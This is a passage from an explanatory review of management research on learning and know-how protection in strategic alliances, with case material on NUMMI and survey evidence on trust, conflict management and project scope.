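Divergence means the partners' technologies had less in common after the alliance began than before. The most likely explanation is that the partners specialised, each relying on the other's skill instead of learning it.

The patents also gave some support to the theory of absorptive capacity. Firms absorbed more from partners whose patents they had already been citing. But firms that spent more of their revenue on R&D absorbed no more than others, and larger firms absorbed less. Among the alliances that converged, partners in the same industry converged less than partners in different industries. This could mean direct competitors guard their knowledge more closely, but the difference did not appear when the researchers analysed each firm separately.

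Patents are a poor guide to know-how, because they record only knowledge that someone has written down. Mowery and colleagues assume that companies tend to pick up know-how along with written knowledge. That is plausible for semiconductors, but if a GM manager learned from Toyota when to stop an assembly line, no patent would show it. The measure also covers whole companies, and the 838 firms in the data had about 14,500 subsidiaries, so an alliance could transform one division and barely affect the company's total. On the other hand, some of the 191 pairs might have converged without an alliance. The 24% is therefore a rough guide to how many partners learned from each other, although the study shows that alliances can lead to specialisation as well as learning.

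Inkpen (2005) is also cautious, writing in *Learning through alliances* that firms usually learn little from their partners. If so, many firms that fear a learning race may be overestimating their partner's ability to learn from them.

### Do they learn unequal amounts?

The sum of the partners' citation rates cannot show which partner learned more. Other researchers have looked at market shares and share prices for signs of unequal learning.

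Pierre Dussauge, Bernard Garrette and Will Mitchell studied 135 alliances between competing carmakers from 1966 to 1995 in *Asymmetric performance* (2004). They distinguish link alliances, in which the partners contribute different capabilities, from scale alliances, in which they contribute similar ones. Two carmakers form a scale alliance when they build a gearbox factory together because neither could use its full capacity alone. NUMMI was closer to a link alliance, since Toyota contributed a car design and a production system while GM contributed its dealers and an idle plant.

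Link alliances should lead to more unequal learning, because one partner's skill may be much easier to pick up than the other's. As expected, the partners' relative market shares changed more in link alliances than in scale alliances. This is consistent with unequal learning but doesn't show that it occurred, because a carmaker's market share also depends on its new models, its prices and the exchange rate. Firms with different strengths may also have had diverging market shares before the alliance began.

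M. V. Shyam Kumar used share prices instead. When two firms announce a joint venture, a researcher can estimate what investors think it is worth to each firm by comparing the change in that firm's share price with the change expected from the market as a whole. In 42% of the 412 joint ventures that Kumar (2007) examined in *Asymmetric wealth gains in joint ventures*, one parent company gained and the other lost. Kumar's explanation is that the losing parent's common benefits were smaller than the harm it would suffer when its partner appropriated its resources.

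The 42% is weaker evidence than it looks. If the announcements had no effect, and each firm's share price was equally likely to beat or trail the market whatever its partner's did, half of the ventures would still have one winner and one loser.

Kumar's later study, *Differential Gains Between Partners in Joint Ventures*, is more informative because it predicts which partner will gain. Kumar reasoned that the partner with less valuable resources should gain more because it has more to take from the other. A sample of 344 ventures fit this pattern. The weaker partner's advantage was larger when it had more bargaining power and absorptive capacity, and smaller when the stronger partner was skilled at managing joint ventures.

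The role of absorptive capacity suggests that learning contributes to these gains. But investors would also value a weak firm's access to a strong partner's resources, even if the firm never learns to do without them. Investors are also guessing on the day of the announcement, before the partners have learned anything from each other.

Kumar's *Value creation in joint venture dyads* (2008) found that ventures created less total value when one parent's resources were worth much more than the other's. Kumar suggests that a wide gap gives the partners more reason to pursue private benefits and less to work on the joint project. This fits Zeng and Hennart's objection that the value of the joint work depends on how the partners expect to treat each other.

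Patents can also help separate common benefits from private ones. In *Determinants of common benefits and private benefits in innovation alliances*, Samant and Kim (2021) examined patents in the American biopharmaceutical industry and distinguished those that partners filed jointly from those they filed separately. They link common benefits to a commitment to exchange know-how. They link private benefits to a firm's absorptive capacity and to how much it knows relative to its partner, because a firm that knows more depends less on the partner.

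Counting patents makes private and common benefits easier to measure, but only roughly. A firm may file a patent alone for an invention that used nothing from its partner, and a joint patent may earn money for only one of its owners. Drug companies also patent a great deal, but this method would miss most of what happens in industries that rely on secrecy.

Unequal gains therefore seem common, and they often go in the direction we would expect if partners learned unequally. However, none of these researchers measured what each partner could do before and after the alliance.

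### Do firms set out to outlearn their partners?

Hamel found an intent to learn by interviewing people in nine alliances. Researchers who work with hundreds of alliances usually have to infer intent from what firms do. Most of them have studied Japanese firms, because American critics accused those firms in particular of having this intent. In 1986, for example, Reich and Mankin published "Joint Ventures with Japan Give Away Our Future" in the *Harvard Business Review*.

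If Japanese firms were trying harder to learn, they should have absorbed more than other firms. Mowery and colleagues' sample included 102 alliances between an American and a Japanese firm. The Japanese firms absorbed no more from their American partners than other foreign firms did. The estimate for them was slightly lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999), in *‘Trojan horse’ or ‘Workhorse’?*, tested the accusation more directly. They call a joint venture a Trojan horse if one firm uses it to take its partner's skills before getting rid of the partner. They followed Japanese firms' joint ventures in the United States over time and found that the Japanese firms did not use them this way.

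*Are Joint Ventures with Local Firms an Efficient Way to Enter a Culturally Distant Market?* (Hennart, Roehl and Hagen, 2002) summarises the reasoning and results of an earlier version of the study, which began with 58 American–Japanese ventures that were manufacturing in the United States in 1980 and followed them until 1989. A Japanese firm that had learned what it wanted could buy out its partner, close the venture and open its own plant, or stay and overcharge the venture for supplies. The researchers considered a buyout most likely, because a new plant takes time to build and an American partner that felt cheated could contribute less, block decisions or report the overcharging to the tax authorities.

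| What had happened by 1989 | Number of ventures |
|---|---|
| The Japanese partner had bought the whole venture | 13 |
| The American partner had bought the whole venture | 7 |
| Ownership had not changed | 21 |
| The venture had gone into liquidation | 4 |
| Missing from the summary | 13 |

Only the 13 Japanese buyouts fit the accusation, against 28 ventures that the American partner bought or whose ownership did not change. If we assume the Japanese partner arranged the liquidations and include them, the count is 17 against 28. If all 13 missing ventures were Japanese buyouts, the count would be roughly even, but that seems unlikely.

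Asking whether most ventures were Trojan horses is also a demanding test, since an American firm looking for a partner would want to know if even one in five was. Comparing the two kinds of buyout may be more revealing. Japanese partners bought out American ones 13 times, and the reverse happened 7 times. With so few buyouts, Japanese partners would have made 13 or more of them about 13% of the time even if each side had been equally likely to buy.

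The outcomes are also ambiguous. An American partner may have sold because it needed the money or wanted to leave the industry, in which case a Japanese buyout is not evidence of learning. A Japanese partner could also have absorbed the American firm's know-how and built a competing plant without changing the venture's ownership. Hennart and colleagues thought this unlikely but accepted that their data could not rule it out.

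In 2002 they therefore tried another test. If joint ventures let Japanese firms take valuable skills, firms that first entered the United States through a joint venture should have grown faster there than firms that entered alone. They compared 65 listed Japanese firms that had started manufacturing in the United States by 1985. They counted each firm's American employees, products and subsidiaries in 1989, and allowed for differences such as how long it had operated in the country and how much cash its parent company generated. Firms that had started with an American partner were not significantly larger on any of the three measures.

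A real advantage can easily go undetected in a sample of 65 firms. The employment figures, for example, are compatible with joint-venture entrants having anywhere from less than half as many employees as the others to about 40% more. Firms that felt least prepared for the American market may have been the most likely to look for a partner. If so, they might have grown even more slowly without one.

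The results from Europe are similar. Ishii and Hennart (2009), in *Do Japanese investors use their joint ventures with European partners in Europe*, identified all the two-partner Japanese–European ventures that were manufacturing in Europe in 1987 and followed them until 1996. More of the ventures fitted cooperative specialisation, in which each partner keeps to what it does best and the venture lasts, than fitted the Trojan horse account. Ishii and Hennart (2010), in *Comparative evolution of Japanese–European joint ventures in Japan and Europe*, found the same result when they included ventures in Japan. The test was somewhat unfair to the Japanese firms, because a venture could have broken up for reasons unrelated to taking knowledge.

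Some firms probably set out to outlearn their partners, and the executive who called collaboration "second best" was fairly open about it. But these studies suggest that such firms are a minority, even among those that critics suspected most. Arora and colleagues read the research the same way.

### Does unequal learning end alliances?

People who regard alliances as unstable often cite how many break up. *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes* (Hennart, Kim and Zeng, 1998) reports that, in well-known studies, between one-third and two-thirds of international joint ventures eventually break up. It argues that the meaning of these figures is unclear, because any foreign subsidiary can fail or be sold, even one with a single owner and therefore no partner to race. Researchers would need to compare joint ventures with wholly owned subsidiaries to learn how much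 instability comes from having a partner, and they still would not know how much of that instability came from learning.

The best statistical evidence that learning changes alliances comes from an earlier study of alliances between competitors in Europe, North America and Asia, Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell's *Learning from competing partners* (2000). Link alliances were more likely to be reorganised, or to be taken over by one partner, while scale alliances were more likely to continue without major changes. The example of the brewer and the distributor suggests roughly this result, because partners that start with the same skills cannot gain bargaining power by learning each other's.

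However, Dussauge and colleagues inferred learning from the outcomes of alliances and did not measure it separately, so their study cannot show that learning caused those outcomes. For example, one partner might take over a link alliance because the other has run out of money. Link and scale alliances were equally likely to shut down, so if unequal learning has the effect that Dussauge and colleagues suggest, it may more often change who controls the joint business than close it.

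This claim has the weakest support of the four. A convincing test would measure what each partner learned each year and check whether alliances with more unequal learning ended sooner.

### What General Motors and Toyota learned

Researchers and former employees have described NUMMI in enough detail to follow both partners' learning over many years. The old Fremont plant had been one of GM's least productive. Unexcused absences often exceeded 20%, and workers had more than 1,000 unresolved grievances (Helper and Henderson, 2014, *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*). Toyota agreed to rehire the union's entire leadership, and 99% of the new plant's first assembly workers came from the old one. NUMMI went on to match the productivity and quality of Toyota's plants in Japan.

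Toyota's own learning was quick. Honda and Nissan were already building cars in the United States, and Toyota was under pressure to do the same. Shook (2009), in *How NUMMI Changed Its Culture*, recalls that building a plant alone would have been quicker and simpler, but that Toyota wanted to learn, and quickly. Its main worry was whether workers with Fremont's reputation would support a system that relied on them to report problems. Toyota had its answer within a year, by which time the plant's quality had gone from the worst in GM to the best and absenteeism had dropped to about 2%.

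GM had a lot to learn. In 1986, its plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours for a standard set of assembly tasks that took 16 hours at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. Framingham had 130 assembly defects for every 100 cars, and Takaoka had 45. Framingham kept about two weeks of parts in stock, while Takaoka kept enough for two hours.

The first ten GM managers went to Toyota City in February 1984. Shook writes in a column for the Lean Enterprise Institute that thousands of GM employees eventually visited NUMMI. But when Shook left Toyota in 1994, GM still could not make a small car at a profit and did not understand Toyota's production system. Helper and Henderson report that the quality rankings of Chevrolet, GM's largest brand, began to approach those of Toyota and Honda only in 2012, 28 years after NUMMI opened. By then, GM's share of the American market had fallen from 46%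 in 1980 to 20% in 2009, and the company had gone bankrupt.

GM had the money to change. Between 1980 and 1985 it spent more than $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than the combined value of Toyota and Honda. Some people suspected Toyota had hidden its best methods. Shook, who helped design the training, insists that "nothing was held back". His loyalties were to Toyota, but the NUMMI workforce's performance supports his account, since Toyota must have taught them the methods that mattered.

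Helper and Henderson give two main reasons for the delay. In the 1970s and 1980s, GM's senior managers denied or misunderstood the threat from Japan because they had been successful for so long. When GM decided to adopt Toyota's methods in the 1990s, it took time to understand them and then struggled to build the relational contracts they required. These are informal understandings that people keep because they value the relationship, not because a court would enforce them. For example, workers will stop the production line only if they trust their supervisor not to punish them for it. GM had long treated its workers and suppliers as interchangeable, so they had little reason to believe such informal promises.

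GM also began by copying individual tools, such as the cord and devices that prevent mistakes, into its other plants (Inkpen 2008, *Knowledge transfer and international joint ventures*). The tools failed because they depended on a team structure that those plants did not have. The first advisers to return from NUMMI were isolated, and their colleagues did not agree on why GM needed to change. Shook likewise thinks many of the visitors understood what they saw but did not know how to change a company of GM's size.

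The situation improved after Jack Smith became GM's chief executive in 1992. Smith had led the team that negotiated the joint venture, so he knew what GM could learn from it. According to Inkpen, GM developed a more systematic way of passing on the knowledge, and used it to set up new plants and change an existing one at Orion. He considers the knowledge from NUMMI a key factor in GM's later gains in quality and productivity. This is compatible with Helper and Henderson's bleaker account, since GM could have improved a great deal but too late.

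So both partners learned, but Toyota got what it wanted much sooner. The comparison is a little unfair to GM, because Toyota only had to find out whether its existing system would work with American employees, while GM had to replace its own. If the venture had been a learning race, Toyota should have left in the 1980s, when it had finished learning, but it did not. The partners had planned to close the venture within twelve years of starting production, and it was still operating in September 2009, about 25 years after it opened.

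Toyota had several reasons to teach a competitor. Most immediately, NUMMI built Toyota's own cars, and the plant could not build them well without training its workers, including managers who would later return to GM. Quality was also worth more to Toyota than to GM. Buyers paid over 20% more for a car from the plant with a Toyota badge than for a nearly identical one with a GM badge. Arora and colleagues suggest a further reason, that teaching a partner encourages it to share.

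Teaching GM also turned out to be fairly safe for Toyota, because GM needed decades to apply what it had seen and Toyota could keep improving in the meantime. Toyota may not have expected this when it signed the agreement. Being so open would have been much riskier with a partner that could apply the same lessons within a year or two.

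## Does trust between partners protect know-how?

Toyota could be open with GM partly because GM was slow to use what it learned. A firm whose partner learns quickly needs some other protection. One possibility is that the partner's staff like and respect the firm's staff too much to take more than the agreement allows, even when they could.

Kale and colleagues call this kind of bond relational capital, which they define as the mutual trust, respect and friendship that individuals in two partner firms develop by working closely together. Because the bond is between individuals, if two chief executives are old friends but their engineers avoid each other, the alliance has little relational capital among the people who hold the know-how.

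Kale and colleagues claim that relational capital helps a firm both to learn from its partner and to protect its own know-how. The claim about protection is more surprising, because the close contact that builds friendship also lets know-how leak. Most earlier researchers had treated learning and protection as mutually exclusive.

### How trust might help with both

Trust helps people learn because it makes their partners more open. An engineer who suspects a visitor will soon work for a competitor can answer every question truthfully and still be little help, by answering late or leaving out the one setting that makes a process work. Kale and colleagues argue that without relational capital, what partners tell each other is less accurate, less complete and less timely.

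To protect know-how, the partners first have to agree, formally or in conversation, which knowledge is off limits, because even a well-meaning visitor can't respect a limit that nobody has set. Relational capital then makes people less willing to take that knowledge when they have the chance. An engineer who learned something from a glance at a colleague's screen might feel bad about it, even though a court could not establish what the engineer had learned.

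Kale and colleagues also cite Gulati's distinction between two kinds of trust. A firm with knowledge-based trust expects its partner to behave well because it has come to know the partner, while a firm with deterrence-based trust expects this because the partner would lose too much by betraying it. Relational capital belongs with the first kind. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a partner that has behaved well for five years may be honest or may never have had the chance to take anything valuable.

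Goodwill can prevent only the deliberate taking of know-how. Inkpen, Minbaeva and Tsang argue in *Unintentional, unavoidable, and beneficial knowledge leakage* that know-how often leaks without anyone intending it. People who trust each other also tend to talk more freely, so relational capital could reduce theft while increasing accidental leakage.

The other part of the theory concerns how partners handle conflict. Kale and colleagues favour an integrative approach, in which the partners look for a solution that suits them both. The partners set up a procedure for resolving disputes, watch for early signs of trouble and involve senior managers from both firms.

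Suppose one firm's engineers keep asking about a process unrelated to the project. If the partners have no procedure for discussing such problems, the other firm might quietly stop answering the engineers' questions. A procedure lets the two firms discuss why the engineers are asking and whether the process is off limits. The engineers learn what they can ask about and that someone is monitoring their requests, and the firms stay on good terms.

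Kale and colleagues therefore expected good conflict management to directly improve both learning and the protection of know-how, and also to build relational capital. They also saw a risk, because know-how can leak more easily when partners communicate more.

### What the survey found

Kale and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 592 American companies with annual sales above $50 million, in industries where alliances are common, such as pharmaceuticals, computers and telecommunications. An executive at each company chose one alliance and passed the questionnaire to a manager who worked on that alliance. The researchers received 278 replies, 212 of them complete.

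The managers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements measured relational capital, including whether the partners had mutual trust and personal friendship at several levels. Six measured conflict management and three measured learning. Only two measured protection, one on whether the company had been able to protect its core skills from the partner and the other on whether it had kept the partner from appropriating its "crown jewels".

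Kale and colleagues first used ordinary regressions, which estimate how closely one measure goes with another when the others stay the same. When the regressions included only relational capital and conflict management, the coefficient for relational capital was 0.43 for learning and 0.40 for protection, and neither result was likely to be due to chance. The coefficients were 0.50 and 0.33 when the researchers also controlled for how well the partners suited each other, the alliance's age and legal form, the partners' nationality and any previous alliances between them.

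None of these extra factors was clearly related to protection. Kale and colleagues found this surprising, because earlier researchers had emphasised shared ownership and previous alliances as safeguards.

### Friendship or conflict management?

The ordinary regressions treat relational capital and conflict management as separate influences, but in theory conflict management helps to build relational capital. Kale and colleagues therefore also used a structural model, which estimates several relationships at once. In this model, conflict management can affect protection both directly and by building relational capital. The table gives the direct effects. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

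| Influence | Direct effect on learning | Direct effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Relational capital | 0.607 (p below 0.001) | 0.130 (p = 0.131) |
| Conflict management | 0.290 (p = 0.009) | 0.332 (p = 0.020) |
| Partner fit | 0.037 (p = 0.409) | 0.090 (p = 0.119) |

Relational capital is still strongly related to learning, but its direct effect on protection is no longer statistically significant. Only conflict management has a significant effect on protection. Kale and colleagues report this in the body of their article but not in the abstract, where they write that relational capital prevents critical know-how from leaking.

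Conflict management might work directly or by building relational capital, and the model lets us compare the two. Conflict management's effect on relational capital is 0.519. Multiplying that by relational capital's own effect on learning, 0.607, gives an indirect effect on learning of about 0.32, slightly more than the direct effect of 0.29. For protection, the indirect effect is 0.519 × 0.130, or about 0.07, compared with a direct effect of 0.33. So if the model is right, about half of conflict management's effect on learning comes through better personal relationships, but most of its effect on protection does not. It may protect know-how mainly by making boundaries clear and letting people know that someone will notice if they cross them.

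The correlations that Kale and colleagues published point the same way. Protection has a correlation of 0.56 with conflict management and 0.45 with relational capital, and those two have a correlation of 0.67 with each other. In a regression with only two influences, these three figures determine the coefficients. For relational capital, the coefficient is

(0.45 − 0.56 × 0.67) ÷ (1 − 0.67²) ≈ 0.14.

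The same calculation gives 0.47 for conflict management. These coefficients are in standard deviations, but they are similar in points on the questionnaire's scale, at 0.13 for relational capital and 0.44 for conflict management. The published regression nearly reverses them, with 0.40 for relational capital and 0.19 for conflict management. Some of the gap may arise because not every manager answered every question, so the two tables may cover slightly different alliances. One of the tables may also contain a mistake. For learning, the same calculation comes close to the published coefficients.

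Even so, friendship may give some protection. In the study, the 95% confidence interval for relational capital's direct effect runs from about −0.04 to 0.30, and the one for conflict management from about 0.05 to 0.61. The intervals overlap so much that relational capital could matter as much as conflict management. The survey supports only the narrower claim that firms which manage conflict jointly tend to report better protection. These firms also tend to have friendlier relations with their partners, but it is unclear whether the friendship adds any protection of its own.

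### Would a trusting firm notice a loss?

Each firm's own managers judged how well it had protected its know-how. If a partner had copied something without anyone noticing, those managers would have reported that the know-how was safe.

This could make trust look protective even if it had no effect. Suppose partners take know-how from 30 of 100 wary firms and 30 of 100 trusting ones. The wary firms check often and discover 20 of their losses, while the trusting firms discover only 10. In a survey, 80% of the wary firms and 90% of the trusting ones would report that they had kept their know-how safe, although only 70% of each group had.

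There is some evidence that close relationships make firms worse at judging their partners. *The evolution of interorganizational relationships in emerging ventures* (2014) draws on fourteen case studies of new ventures developing products with other firms. Many of the entrepreneurs formed strong emotional bonds with their partners. In many cases these bonds clouded their judgement of what the partner could do, which led to problems that threatened the venture's survival. The entrepreneurs misjudged their partners' ability rather than their honesty, but an entrepreneur who is slow to notice a trusted partner's poor work may also be slow to notice that the partner is copying the venture's know-how.

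The result for conflict management is less open to this objection. One of the statements used to measure it concerned whether managers closely monitored contact between the partners. Firms that monitor more should discover more of their losses, which would make their protection look worse, yet they reported better protection.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. Two firms that have worked together for years without either taking the other's know-how may come to trust each other as a result. A manager who is pleased with an alliance may also give it high marks for everything. The executives chose which alliance to report on, and they may have preferred successful ones.

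Kale and colleagues acknowledge that they heard from only one partner in each alliance and relied on managers' perceptions. They also accept that a one-time survey can't support strong conclusions about causes. They tested a version of the model in which relational capital leads to better conflict management, but it fitted the data less well. They left it to future researchers to study whether successful protection builds relational capital.

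### When the partner is a competitor

Trust may work differently when the partner is a rival. *Partner trustworthiness, knowledge flow in strategic alliances, and firm competitiveness* (2016) used a survey of 205 firms to compare alliances between competitors with other alliances. In both, firms learned more from partners they considered trustworthy. When the partners did not compete, trustworthiness was also associated with less knowledge leakage. Between competitors, leakage fell as trustworthiness increased up to a point, then rose again.

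A plausible explanation is that a fairly trustworthy rival takes less than an untrustworthy one, but a firm that trusts its rival completely stops checking what it gives away. Unnoticed losses are unlikely to explain the upturn in leakage at high trust, because if very trusting firms overlook some of their losses, a survey will underestimate their leakage and the real increase may be steeper.

Walter, Walter and Müller (2015), in *Formalization, communication quality, and opportunistic behavior in R&D alliances between competitors*, studied 82 such alliances. Good communication was associated with less of both kinds of opportunism they distinguished, manipulating the partner and appropriating its knowledge. Extensive formal rules were associated with more opportunism, although this may be partly because firms write more rules when they already expect to be cheated. Walter and colleagues advise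 managers to communicate openly while keeping some "healthy distrust". The finding on communication fits the earlier survey's result for conflict management, which depends heavily on communication.

Formal arrangements may still help if they give people a reason to talk, even people who don't like each other. Devarakonda and Reuer (2018), in *Knowledge sharing and safeguarding in R&D collaborations*, examined biotechnology alliances in which the partners did not share ownership. Some contracts set up a joint committee, with staff from both firms and clearly defined authority over part of the work. The committees helped knowledge flow within the alliance's scope and protected firms against misappropriation. They protected firms most when the partner valued the knowledge highly or was well able to absorb it, which is when a firm is in most danger of losing a learning race.

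Trust can also support a contract. *Competition, formal governance and trust in alliances* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants made 31,662 choices in 1,009 simulated alliances, some with termination clauses. Trust and these clauses worked best together, especially when competition was strong. Participants had to build trust early and repair it later. Because the experiment recorded what people did, it did not depend on managers' opinions of their partners. But it measured whether alliances succeeded, and an alliance can succeed even when one partner has lost know-how.

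A more recent study, *Trading with the enemy* (Li, Gomulya and Wang, 2026), used records of player transactions between teams in the National Basketball Association. Teams were generally less willing to deal with each other when under more competitive pressure. They were more willing if key people on the two teams had cooperated before, and a history of rivalry did not significantly weaken this effect.

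Li and colleagues' evidence, which doesn't rely on a questionnaire, therefore supports the first half of the original claim, that personal ties make rivals more willing to exchange something valuable. They can't test the second half, because everyone can see which team has a traded player, whereas a firm that shares know-how may not find out where it ends up.

Personal trust may also be harder to rely on in larger groups. Five firms have ten relationships to maintain instead of the one between two firms, and a single careless firm can leak know-how that all five share. *Designing, managing and sustaining coopetition* (Konyalioglu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,104 articles on cooperation between competitors and found that the field has moved away from trust between two partners and towards larger groups.

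### Trust in a long alliance

Harbir Singh, who co-wrote the 2000 survey, later argued with Dyer and Hesterly in *The Relational View Revisited* (2018) that informal trust, repeated alliances and investments tailored to one partner often create value at first but may later reduce an alliance's performance.

Dyer and colleagues start from the idea that many partners come together because each has something the other lacks. The benefit of combining what they have can fade over time, and changes inside or outside the alliance can then make the partners compete harder over the value that remains. According to Dyer and colleagues, how quickly an alliance creates value and how quickly it is likely to dissolve depend on how much the partners' resources rely on each other.

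This argument is theoretical, but it raises a practical problem for a firm that relies on trust. Its engineers may get used to sharing freely while the joint work is valuable to both sides. If that work later loses much of its value, the partner has less to lose by taking know-how, but the engineers may keep sharing out of habit.

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies, suggests that trust may not last. *Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* combined 168 tests of what makes firms trust each other. Zhong, in *Three empirical essays on trust in interorganizational relationships*, also used meta-analysis and found that trust tends to be highest in relationships of middling length. Firms that had made investments specific to a partner trusted that partner less, perhaps because they had more to lose.

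Too much trust in a partner's goodwill may also make the joint work less productive. *Trust and knowledge creation* reports on a survey of 196 research and development alliances in China. Partners created more new knowledge the more they trusted each other's competence. Trust in each other's goodwill helped only up to a point, after which partners created less, possibly because friendly partners become reluctant to criticise each other's ideas.

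Other meta-analyses are more favourable to trust. Bai, Su, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Calculative trust, relational trust, and organizational performance*, combined 60 studies and found that better performance is associated with both calculative trust, which rests on what a partner stands to gain or lose, and relational trust, which rests on the relationship itself. The two work in different ways, with relational trust improving performance through communication and commitment. *How managers can build trust in strategic alliances*, based on 64 studies, also found a strong relationship between trust and performance. Partners' behaviour during the alliance mattered more for building trust than their characteristics or the institutions around them.

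These results are good reasons to want a trustworthy partner, but they concern how well an alliance performs rather than whether it protects each partner's know-how. A joint project can perform well in the same year that one partner learns enough to do without the other.

### When people leave

Relational capital belongs to individuals, so a firm may lose it when they change jobs. Suppose an engineer has spent four years building a good relationship with a partner's team and knows which subjects to avoid. A replacement can read the contract but may know nothing about the informal understandings that developed alongside it.

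Bermiss and Greenbaum (2016), in *Loyal to Whom?*, used data on all state-level lobbyists in Texas and their clients from 2001 to 2009 to study what happens to business relationships when a lobbyist changes firms. The client was more likely to stay with the old firm than to follow the lobbyist, but this depended on how long the two had worked together, how much attention the client had received and whether the client also knew someone else at the firm.

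Close personal ties were a good predictor of which business relationships would survive, but only until the lobbyists moved. Bermiss and Greenbaum suggest that power and dependence may then matter more than personal loyalty.

The comparison with lobbyists suggests that a firm should not let an alliance depend on one friendship, though it applies only loosely, because a lobbyist's client is not a competitor trying to learn the business. Several people on each side could get to know each other, so that someone still remembers what the partners agreed after a colleague leaves. A departing employee may also take know-how to a competitor, as Nypro's managers feared.

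Trust can also decline without anyone leaving. Brattström and Faems followed an alliance in which one partner had factions with different interests and beliefs. Decision-makers at both firms kept renewing their formal commitments while trust between them fell. Friendly relations with one department of a partner may therefore not protect a firm's know-how from another department, and a renewed contract is poor evidence that trust remains.

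### When betrayal becomes more profitable

Researchers have tested how much temptation a business relationship can withstand in markets that are simpler than alliances. Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* gives the principle behind the research as "a relationship is only as valuable as the largest temptation it can resist". Kenyan rose growers, for example, supply regular foreign buyers without enforceable contracts, and could sell the same flowers at the Dutch auctions instead. Auction prices are very high before Valentine's Day, but the growers continue to supply their regular buyers for less than the auction price.

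The same reasoning applies to know-how, with one complication. A rose buyer knows at once if the flowers do not arrive, but a firm may never find out that its partner has copied a process. Suppose a partner values the future of the alliance at *V*, could gain *T* by taking know-how that is off limits, and would lose the alliance only if the firm noticed, which has probability *p*. A partner that cares only about money will hold back if

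*p* × *V* > *T*.

If *V* is 40 and the firm has an even chance of noticing, a partner that takes the know-how can expect to lose 20 on average. It would therefore leave the know-how alone if it stood to gain only 15. If a new market raised the know-how's value to 60, the partner would take it even if it was certain to lose the alliance.

Monitoring raises *p*, which may be one reason why conflict management protects know-how. Friendship also makes people reluctant to do harm, even if they wouldn't be caught. But the engineer who feels this reluctance may not be the person who decides. Senior managers who might not have thought about the know-how when it was worth 15 may, once it is worth 60, tell the engineer to write down everything the team has learned.

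In the international coffee trade, a relationship between a coffee mill and a buyer is worth an average of 44% of the value of their sales contracts, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Relationships for Financing in the International Coffee Market*. That is a large share, but the gain from breaking a contract can be larger. In *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, Blouin and Macchiavello studied contracts for later delivery of coffee. Sellers broke more fixed-price contracts when market prices rose unexpectedly. The researchers estimate that about half of the defaults they observed were strategic, meaning the sellers could have delivered but chose not to.

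Competition can weaken informal agreements. VoxDev's *The dangers of emerging-market competition* reports that coffee mills in Rwanda with more competitors nearby had fewer informal long-term agreements with farmers, partly because the farmers were more tempted to break them. Similarly, a partner in an alliance may find it harder to keep a promise if a third firm offers to pay for what it has learned.

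Older relationships aren't necessarily safer. Macchiavello and Morjaria found in *The Value of Relationships* that relationships between rose growers and buyers became more valuable with age. But when an outside shock reduced the supply of roses, deliveries were lower in both new and old relationships than in those of intermediate age. Deliveries were likely lower in the older relationships because those growers had already proved they were reliable, so one missed delivery would do less damage to their reputation.

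Unexpected price rises did not lead coffee sellers to default more often on contracts whose price moved with the market. Those sellers had little reason to default, because their regular buyers had to pay more too. No contract can adjust the price of know-how so precisely, but a firm can make betrayal less tempting by limiting how much valuable know-how its partner sees.

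## Can a narrower project limit what a partner learns?

Firms can plan joint work so that it exposes less of their know-how to a partner. They can choose a field far from the one they compete in, divide the project into parts that each firm does separately, or send all exchanges through a few designated people.

None of these hides everything. Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, argue that almost any research alliance will reveal something about where a firm's research is heading, how well it performs and which of its employees are worth hiring away. A firm has a better chance of protecting written knowledge, such as designs and formulas, and the practical skill in its routines.

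### Choosing the field, dividing the work and using gatekeepers

In the mid-1990s, rival chip makers worked together in an area where they did not compete, preparing to replace silicon wafers 200 millimetres across with 300-millimetre ones. A larger wafer holds more chips, but the change required new equipment throughout the factory, which would probably cost over $10 billion to develop. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) describes how 13 firms from America, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan formed a consortium to test the equipment, while ten Japanese firms formed another. The industry had used ten different systems for carrying the old wafers, and the consortia agreed to accept only two for the new ones.

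An engineer can discuss wafer carriers without revealing how to design a chip. The joint work was still valuable, because no firm wanted to do it alone. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size, and both concluded that getting the new equipment first had not been worth the cost. Projects that are both safe to share and valuable are hard to find, because firms tend to compete over whatever matters most to their profits, and if they avoid all of that, they may have little left worth doing together.

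Dividing the work lets firms cooperate on projects closer to their main business. Suppose one firm develops a battery and another its charger. They have to agree on the voltage, the plug and the size, but neither needs to see how the other designs or makes its part. This protects most of the know-how behind each part, and a contract can cover the few documents they exchange.

But partners who divide a project solve fewer problems together. If the battery overheats, the fault could be in either part, and engineers who understand only their own half will take longer to find it. Oxley and Sampson cite research showing that companies develop better products, and develop them faster, when research, manufacturing and marketing staff overlap their work and talk constantly, and partners lose some of this benefit when they divide a project.

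If a firm uses a gatekeeper, the partner's engineers send their questions to that person, who decides what to answer and can keep a record of the questions. This works best for written knowledge, because the gatekeeper can read a document before sending it. It also prevents casual leaks in conversation.

But know-how passes mainly through repeated, direct contact, so a strict gatekeeper also blocks know-how that the project needs. A gatekeeper who doesn't understand the work may miss a sensitive detail, but the partner might want to hire one who does. If the two firms' engineers share a laboratory, a gatekeeper can control little of what they learn from each other.

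There is little evidence on whether gatekeepers work. Kapmeier's simulation treats them as completely effective, so it cannot show whether they are. The nearest real example is the joint committees that Devarakonda and Reuer studied. Those committees did protect know-how, but they also had authority over the work itself.

### What competitors leave out of an alliance

Oxley and Sampson studied 208 R&D alliances that began in 1996, each involving at least one firm connected with electronics or telecommunications equipment. They took the alliances from a commercial database of public announcements, and about 85% included an American firm. They counted an alliance as narrow if the partners did only R&D together, and as broad if they also manufactured or marketed something together. Of the 208 alliances, 131 (63%) were narrow.

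Oxley and Sampson measured competition by whether partners had the same main industry and whether they had headquarters in the same country. They acknowledge that the second measure is rough, because electronics firms often compete across borders. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages they published.

| Partners | Alliances | Share confined to R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Same industry | 28 | 71% |
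| Different industries | 180 | 62% |
| Same country | 121 | 71% |
| Different countries | 87 | 52% |

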